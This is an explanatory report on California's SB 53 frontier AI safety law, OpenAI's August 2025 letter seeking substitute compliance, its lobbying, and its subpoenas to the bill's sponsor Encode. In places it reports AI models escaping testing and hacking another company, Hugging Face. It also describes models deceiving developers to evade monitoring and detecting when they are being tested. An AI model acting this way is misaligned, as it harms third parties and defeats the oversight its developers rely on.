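# OpenAI and California's SB 53: from resisting the law in 2025 to seeking a stronger one in 2026

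## What does SB 53 require of AI developers?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is California's law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. OpenAI pushed back against it in 2025, while the state legislature was still debating the bill. On August 21, 2026, the company asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the request came after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, pointed out that the law did not cover that hack. It was excluded by the way the law defines a handful of terms.

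### The veto of SB 1047 and the second attempt

SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to regulate these models. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to test them for the ability to cause critical harm. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology-policy think tank, describes SB 1047's most controversial provisions. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, put safeguards in place before training began, undergo independent audits every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

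Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone while Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that large systems would face strict standards even when they did something trivial. He wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

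In his press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said Newsom's veto message faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that the veto left the companies with unenforceable voluntary commitments. He had some grounds for the first complaint, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses computing power and money to determine which companies it covers.

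Newsom assigned the analysis he wanted to a working group led by three experts: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On June 17, 2025, the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report endorsed no particular bill but offered eight principles with the motto "trust but verify". It argued that companies hold most of the expertise, so policy should build on what they know, but should also make them publish information and give outsiders ways to check it. It favored disclosure requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting things that go wrong after a model's release.

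Bommasani and colleagues were addressing what an international scientific report on AI safety had called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late. They proposed rules that would first produce evidence. They also recorded how much had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI had rated its own models a "Medium" risk for cybersecurity, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. New findings suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested. The group listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing, about a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On Newsom's objection to thresholds, they took a middle position, arguing that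 thresholds are often imperfect but that a law needs them, and that policymakers should be able to revise or replace them.

By then SB 53 already existed in a smaller form. LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB53* (2025), dates its introduction to January 7, 2025. The early version covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding publication and reporting duties based on the working group's recommendations. Amendments then narrowed the bill again, and in mid-September the Assembly passed it 59–7 and the Senate agreed 29–8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection,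 described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The advocacy group Encode, also known as Encode Justice, was one of SB 53's three sponsors. Encode's Nathan Calvin became one of the most persistent critics of OpenAI's conduct over the bill. He had also worked on SB 1047, as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of that bill's sponsors. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane most often made the company's case.

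### Which companies the law covers

SB 53's requirements for AI developers depend on the term "frontier model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text as enacted, defines this as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind chatbots are examples. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company can exceed the threshold by further training an earlier model.

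A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. OpenAI has billions of dollars in annual revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer, so every duty in the law applies to it.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
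|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year |
| New or substantially modified model | Publish a basic transparency report | Add summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| Internal use of models | No regular filing | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
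| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; give notice of rights | Run an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and recommend whether to change them. Only a new act of the legislature can change them.

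### What developers must publish and file

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers have to produce. In it, a company describes how it manages catastrophic risk, covering ten topics set by the law. These include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. They also include the company's use of outside assessors, its response to critical safety incidents, and its security for the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does, so anyone who copies them has the model.) The last topic is risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

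The law sets no standard for any of this. According to the committee's staff, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy the duty to publish with a framework that described rather little. But the law separately requires the company to comply with its framework, and a violation can bring a fine, so the state in effect holds each company to its own rules. This may reward vague promises. However, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it cannot quietly drop a promise it has already made.

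*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as designed so that companies choose their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn for later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The report also lists what California still has to strengthen, including its capacity to evaluate models and the flow of information to the government about serious incidents.

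The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report needs to give only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Many AI companies already publish a "system card" describing a model's abilities and risks with each release, and the law accepts one in place of a separate report if it contains the required information.

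SB 53 requires a transparency report for a model only if the company deploys it, which means letting a third party use, copy or alter the model, or combine it with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no report, however capable it is.

Large frontier developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform Cal OES in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need may read them. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national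 security. They must then describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents rests on two definitions, one inside the other. The inner one is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must reach a threshold: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must also come from a frontier model doing one of three things:

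- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted text, a catastrophic risk must involve both a threshold amount of harm and one of the listed types of conduct, so a cyberattack qualifies only if the foreseeable harm reaches the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the two as alternatives, which would make any unsupervised cyberattack a catastrophic risk. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and risks from information that people could find in much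 the same form elsewhere.

A "critical safety incident" is then any of these four events:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration of them, if death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

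Developers must report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model only if someone has been hurt. (The Future of Privacy Forum adds "major property damage" to the loss-of-control clause, but the enacted text does not include it.) They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which on the natural reading has to reach 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Deception is the only event they must report when no harm has occurred, and the conditions are narrow. It does not count if a model deceives another company, or deceives its developer in a test built to provoke deception. An AI model could therefore break into a stranger's computers and take data without triggering any of the harm-based clauses, a gap that became important after the Hugging Face incident.

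A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be the police or a public safety agency, and need not be Cal OES. The report to Cal OES must include the date, a short, plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES is required to review only those from developers.

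These reports are also exempt from the public records law. Cal OES or the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. The act does not require a public description of any individual incident.

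### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees are an important check on this reporting because so much of it is confidential and the companies control it. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own superiors, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists.

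SB 53's added whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, as well as engineers in other departments who happen to discover a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized this narrow coverage and attributed it to late amendments. The criticism seems largely right, though California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. Those employees lack the added protection for reporting a grave danger that breaks no law, and that could be most dangers, since SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

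The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. A large frontier developer must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but withhold each report from anyone accused in it. The whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers foundation models below the frontier and thefts of weights that cause only property damage, but this does not affect what a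 company must report to Cal OES.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. The developer is liable if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a false statement the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model with $100 million in computing costs could have brought a fine of about $10 million. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has duties under SB 53 but faces no civil penalty under the act for neglecting them, though its employees can still sue over retaliation.

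### Room for a federal standard

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government and as a model for the nation. Newsom wrote in his *SB 53 Signing Message* that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, California would need to act again to align state and federal rules so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements.

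SB 53 already allows some alignment with federal rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule meets its incident-reporting duties under SB 53 as long as it does so, and violates the California act if it doesn't. The option covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still publish its transparency reports, and a large developer must also keep its framework and send Cal OES its summaries of risk from internal use.

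## What did OpenAI ask Governor Newsom for in August 2025?

On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the state Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked the state to consider developers of frontier models compliant with California's AI safety rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

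Lehane did not name SB 53, referring only to requirements "being contemplated in California", but the bill was the obvious target. In July, Wiener had added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, and Lehane's proposal would have made those duties optional for any company that signed a different agreement.

OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a post titled *OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. It reached more of the bill's supporters in early September, when a former AI policy researcher shared it on X, according to Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Some later accounts get the timing wrong. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, for example, places OpenAI's request after the law was "on the books", but Lehane wrote seven weeks before Newsom signed it, when legislators could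 still amend the bill and Newsom could still veto it.

### Signing as compliance

Lehane offered companies two routes. One was to sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps developers show that they comply with the EU AI Act, a binding law. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. The other was to reach an agreement with a federal body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of its models' capabilities relevant to national security.

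The letter's central sentence joins these routes with "or", so a CAISI agreement alone would have been enough, even for a company that refused to sign the European code. Under that sentence, a company would also count as compliant once it signed the code or entered into the agreement, whether or not it did what either one required. Lehane set no minimum for what a "safety-oriented agreement" had to contain, so a promise to let an agency test one model for one kind of danger might have qualified. He also did not limit which of the state's requirements the agreement would satisfy.

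OpenAI repeated the stronger version of the request in its post, asking California to treat developers as compliant "when they have entered into" a federal agreement or signed a parallel framework. The company would have qualified at once. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the European code, and the post described the code as signed. An earlier passage in his letter allows a milder reading. There he wrote of "integrating the provisions" of the code and of CAISI agreements into California's system, which could mean that the state would adopt those provisions as its own and check that companies followed them.

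OpenAI made the same request in both documents but changed the emphasis. Lehane opened with "emerging global standards" and the European code. In the post, OpenAI put the federal agreement first and described the global standards as emerging "by virtue of US leadership".

### What a CAISI agreement would have replaced

An invented example, based on the duties in the final law, shows how much the proposal covered. The legislature had not yet settled those duties when Lehane wrote. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a frontier model. In January, it signs an agreement that lets CAISI test its models for hacking ability before release. In March, it releases a new model. In June, it discovers that the model has been deceiving staff to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July, one of its safety engineers concludes that managers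 are hiding the problem.

Under Lehane's proposal, the January agreement would have satisfied the company's duties to publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments with the March release, and keep Cal OES informed of the risks from internal use. CAISI would have seen the results of its own hacking tests, but the public might have seen nothing, because publishing would have been voluntary. The attorney general also could not have fined the company under SB 53 for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

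*SB 53 might actually pass*, a September 2025 Transformer newsletter, pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues an AI company. A confidential agreement with a federal agency would be much less useful to them.

The June discovery is a critical safety incident under SB 53. Under the proposal, the company would have had no separate duty to report it to California. CAISI would have learned of the incident only if the agreement required the company to report it or the company chose to, and an agreement to test models before release doesn't have to cover what happens afterward.

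The engineer's position in July is less clear. SB 53 places its whistleblower rules in the state's Labor Code, apart from the duties to publish and report, so legislators could have exempted companies from those duties without touching the whistleblower rules. Lehane did not suggest this. Even if the rules had survived, they would have protected the engineer less. They cover reports of violations and of catastrophic danger, but employees have hardly any violations to report if the state already considers their company compliant, so the engineer would have had to rely on the danger alone. This would have been a serious loss, because Transformer judged that catching a company in a broken safety promise would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

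Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, made a similar argument to Goldman after Newsom signed the law, saying the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key safety and transparency requirements. Calvin had a stake in the bill, but the letter's wording supports his argument.

### OpenAI's reasons

Lehane mainly argued that California should avoid rules that repeated or contradicted those of other democratic governments. He wrote that the European code already created requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". In its post, OpenAI added that some 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year, and warned that they could create a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation without making anyone safer.

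He also argued that national programs could carry out reviews and tests "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He wrote that a state "genuinely interested in safety" should give companies a reason to work with the agencies best equipped for such tests.

Lehane asked for smaller developers to be exempt from rules that larger companies were better able to bear, and he warned against a liability regime that would drive startups out of California. He did not want the state to create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. OpenAI wrote in its post that CEQA had made housing dramatically harder to build because people had not understood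 the law's broader effects.

Finally, Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards held back their American rivals. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had burdened California's aerospace industry. He presented the proposal as a chance for the state to lead, and said OpenAI would be excited to consider being the first to sign a "California Approach" built on the federal and European frameworks.

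### The annotated copy and other replies

In September 2025, a copy of the letter circulated with critical notes inserted between its paragraphs. The copy doesn't name the notes' author, but it was almost certainly Miles Brundage. In *OpenAI #14*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) directed readers to in-line responses by Brundage and quoted a September 1 thread in which Brundage made many of the same points. Brundage was a longtime policy researcher at OpenAI who left in October 2024, complaining of constraints on what he could publish, according to Lapowsky in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. He knew the field well and was not neutral about the company.

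Brundage objected that Lehane treated a voluntary testing agreement as regulation. OpenAI could leave its arrangement with CAISI at any time, and nothing obliged it to act on worrying test results. CAISI was not a regulator, and by Brundage's count it had only about 12 technical staff. Lehane's letter did not address these points. He wrote that OpenAI had "formally committed" to the evaluations, but he did not say what would happen if a company withdrew. Read literally, his proposal would have covered a company that signed an agreement and left it a month later.

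The European code is a stronger substitute because it is backed by the AI Act, which developers selling models in Europe must follow whether or not they sign the code. Brundage objected that the code demands less openness. He wrote that SB 53 required companies to publish certain safety documents outright, while the code required publication only as far as it was "necessary" for certain purposes. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, likewise described the code's transparency provisions as mostly a matter of informing regulators and customers. Lehane never mentioned publication, incident reports or whistleblowers, which were the substance of SB 53. He claimed only that the code resembled "many" of California's planned requirements, but he asked the state to treat companies that signed it as meeting all of them.

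Brundage also pointed out that a company can sign the code without following it. If a signatory broke the code and European officials took no action, California would have had no way to verify compliance or enforce it. A company might also offer one model in Europe and a less carefully safeguarded one in California. The enforcement dates strengthen this objection, because SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the European Commission was not due to begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. For the seven months in between, neither California nor the Commission would have enforced these duties against a signatory. Lehane wrote that his approach would "ensure that companies adhere" to the outside frameworks, but he proposed no way for the state to do so.

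His argument about testing was stronger. Even nomadsvagabonds accepted that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats, but SB 53 does not require the state to do so. The law requires companies to describe their own assessments and report certain incidents, and California can receive those reports without a laboratory. It does need some expertise to judge whether they are accurate, and the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2026 that the state still had to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. That is a reason for California to get help from CAISI, but it does not justify letting a company that works with CAISI stop reporting to the state.

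The argument about startups was a little stronger in August than it was by September. When Lehane wrote, the bill covered developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue and would have required independent audits from 2030. On August 29, the Assembly Appropriations Committee raised the threshold to $500 million and removed the audits. Still, few people would call a company with $100 million in revenue an early-stage startup, and by then the sponsors had already dropped the liability provisions of SB 1047. Exempting small companies would also have been a separate measure from substitute compliance, which mainly helped companies that, like OpenAI, already had such agreements.

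OpenAI came close to conceding this in its post: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later, after OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, attributed that line to the letter, but it appears only in the post. The mistake is small, since OpenAI published the two together and Lehane made a similar point in milder words. But the line weakens the case for the main proposal, because cost is a poor reason to excuse large firms from state rules if they can absorb it.

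The comparison with CEQA was weak. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a model before its release, and it gives rivals or neighbors no way to block one in court. OpenAI could reply that its point was about unforeseen effects, which are hard to find in a bill's text, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the reviews and lawsuits over individual projects that cause delays under CEQA. The argument about China depends on how heavy the burden is, and Lehane gave no estimate. It also applies to the European code he was recommending, since a Chinese company that does not sell in Europe can ignore that too.

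OpenAI's best argument was about duplication. Describing the same test in different formats for several governments is extra work that doesn't improve safety. nomadsvagabonds drew a useful distinction between harmonization, in which governments align their definitions and paperwork but each can still enforce its own law, and substitution, in which one framework replaces another. Lehane used the language of harmonization, but he asked for one framework to replace another. Several of the lines that nomadsvagabonds presents as quotations from Lehane do not appear in his letter, but the distinction applies to what he wrote.

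The final law contains a good deal of harmonization. The California Legislature required large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, so a company can build on the work it does for the European code. It also barred cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The law allows substitution only for incident reporting, where a company may follow an equivalent federal rule instead. This option is much narrower than the one Lehane proposed, and a company that uses it must meet the federal rule. A CAISI agreement could still override part of SB 53, because the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For instance, if such a contract forbade a company to reveal a classified test result, the company would not have to publish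 that result, but its other duties under the act would remain.

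## Did OpenAI oppose SB 53 before it passed?

Most news coverage in 2026 says OpenAI opposed or fought SB 53, while the company says it has supported the law. Accounts already conflicted when Newsom signed it. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counted Meta and OpenAI "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill", but *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (meetrajeshwar, 2025) said neither company had publicly opposed it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as opposing a bill.

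### The formal positions

In the California legislature, "oppose" is a formal position. Companies and interest groups write to the committee considering a bill, and the committee's staff list them as supporting it, opposing it, or opposing it unless it is amended. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compiled such a list for a hearing on September 11, 2025, two days before the legislature passed SB 53.

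The staff's summary lists two opponents, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. It also lists three groups that opposed the bill unless amended: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and TechNet. The full register adds the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation as opponents, and the Insights Association as opposed unless amended. All nine are business groups. A year earlier, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

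OpenAI took no position on SB 53 in the formal record. It is not among the nine listed opponents or the more than 50 listed supporters, which include Anthropic, the University of California, labor unions and small AI safety groups.

OpenAI's absence from the register is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks. Lehane's August letter asking for substitute compliance would not have put OpenAI on the register, however hostile it was, because he sent it to the governor rather than a committee and did not name the bill. A company can also oppose a bill through its trade groups. The staff listed the nine groups but not their members, so the register does not show whether OpenAI paid dues to any of them or had a say in their positions.

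The trade groups' position on SB 53 is a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet sent the committee a joint letter arguing that the bill should not depend on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build dangerous models too. OpenAI's Lehane, by contrast, had asked for lighter treatment of smaller developers. The three groups also objected to the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The final law included the summaries, the whistleblower rules and the $1 million maximum fine.

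A preference for federal rules does not by itself explain why OpenAI withheld its support, because Anthropic shared that preference and still supported the bill. In its letter to the same committee, Anthropic wrote that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that the technology would advance before Washington agreed on rules. It also pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had safety practices similar to those SB 53 would require.

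### Lobbying out of public view

*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a Transformer article from early September 2025, reported that tech companies were "quietly pushing back" against SB 53, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspaper opinion pieces. They complained that the bill would force them to file needless paperwork and reveal trade secrets, and would add to a patchwork of state laws. Transformer did not say which companies had made which complaints, but it cited a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year, including Lehane.

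OpenAI spent little on lobbying in Sacramento. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that the company first lobbied California officials in 2024, spending nearly $140,000 that year and a little over $155,000 in 2025. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than $200,000, Google more than $3.5 million and Meta at least $4.6 million. These totals cover all state lobbying, so they do not show how much OpenAI spent on SB 53. They also do not show which side a company took, since Anthropic supported the bill and outspent OpenAI. Still, they make it difficult to call OpenAI one of the largest opponents, at least by spending on lobbyists. GovTech also pointed to the millions of dollars that the wider industry had put into political committees. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed one of these, Leading the Future, but its money was for elections.

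In *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*, the Tech Oversight Project gave a much higher figure for OpenAI's lobbying, $1.7 million in the first half of 2025 alone, but didn't say whether this was state or federal spending. If CalMatters is right about California, nearly all of that money must have been spent outside the state. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on tech companies, also accused OpenAI of trying for months to water down SB 53. Its evidence for that lobbying was the letter to Newsom.

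Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, read that letter similarly. In a thread that thezvi quoted, he wrote that OpenAI was trying to water down the bill. He doubted the company's stated wish for federal leadership because it had never laid out coherent principles for a federal AI law. He thought the real strategy was to "make number of bills go down". Brundage was inferring OpenAI's motive, but he was right that Lehane had offered no federal law to replace California's.

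### The amendments and who asked for them

SB 53 was strongest in July 2025. By the time it reached the Assembly floor in September, legislators had narrowed it in more than a dozen ways. The committee's staff wrote that legislators did this "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the changes that mattered most to large developers.

| | Before the amendments | In the final bill |
|---|---|---|
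| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected as whistleblowers | Not covered |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
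| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Subject to public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |

Legislators also excluded foundation models below the computing threshold, allowed a defense for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that had caused harm. At least one change made the bill stricter. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the September 5 amendments lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50.

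The newspaper tried to find out who had asked for the changes, but mostly failed. The first amendments came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in secret which bills will go forward. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The two industry participants he named were Anthropic, which gave technical help, and TechNet, which held talks with Wiener. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the reporter asked his staff who had been involved in particular edits, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

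OpenAI's Lehane wrote after the signing that the company had "worked to improve SB 53". Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said it had commented on harmonizing the bill with other standards.

None of this links OpenAI to a particular amendment. The timing suggests a possible connection, since the Appropriations Committee dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold on August 29, less than three weeks after Lehane wrote to Newsom. But Lehane had asked for substitute compliance and lighter treatment of smaller developers. The higher threshold fits the second request, but it didn't help OpenAI, whose revenue was far above both the old and new thresholds. Dropping the audits and cutting the maximum fine did help OpenAI, but they helped Anthropic and the other large developers just as much.

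Another plausible explanation is that Wiener needed Newsom's signature. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, and his office took part in the talks on SB 53. The report of Newsom's working group can't explain everything that legislators removed, because the committee's staff noted that the deleted audits were in line with the report's advice. Several people may well have wanted the audits removed.

### The subpoenas to Encode and its lawyer

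The most bitter dispute of the campaign began in early August 2025, around the time of Lehane's letter, when OpenAI served two subpoenas for documents. One went to Encode, a sponsor of SB 53 with three full-time employees, and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home on a Tuesday evening as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

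OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Elon Musk, who had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. One issue in the case was OpenAI's plan to restructure, which critics saw as a conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but described them as requests for information about links to Musk and to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53, including texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind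 them. He also wrote that Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. Calvin told Goldman that he had waited to disclose the demand because he did not want the news to be about a fight between Encode and OpenAI while legislators were still deciding on the bill's merits.

Kwon replied the same day and published the full list of nine requests, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Six of them concern Musk or takeover bids for OpenAI. OpenAI asked, for example, whether Musk had helped to found Encode, given it money or coordinated its campaigns. In the other three, which go well beyond Musk, OpenAI asked for the identity of everyone who had funded Encode, all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The last request mentions coordination with Musk only as one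 example of what it covers.

Calvin's account was accurate on this point, and the full text made OpenAI look worse than the September reporting had. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that SB 53 was a whistleblower bill and that some of the messages might involve former OpenAI employees. If Encode had complied, OpenAI could have learned which of them had talked to the bill's sponsors.

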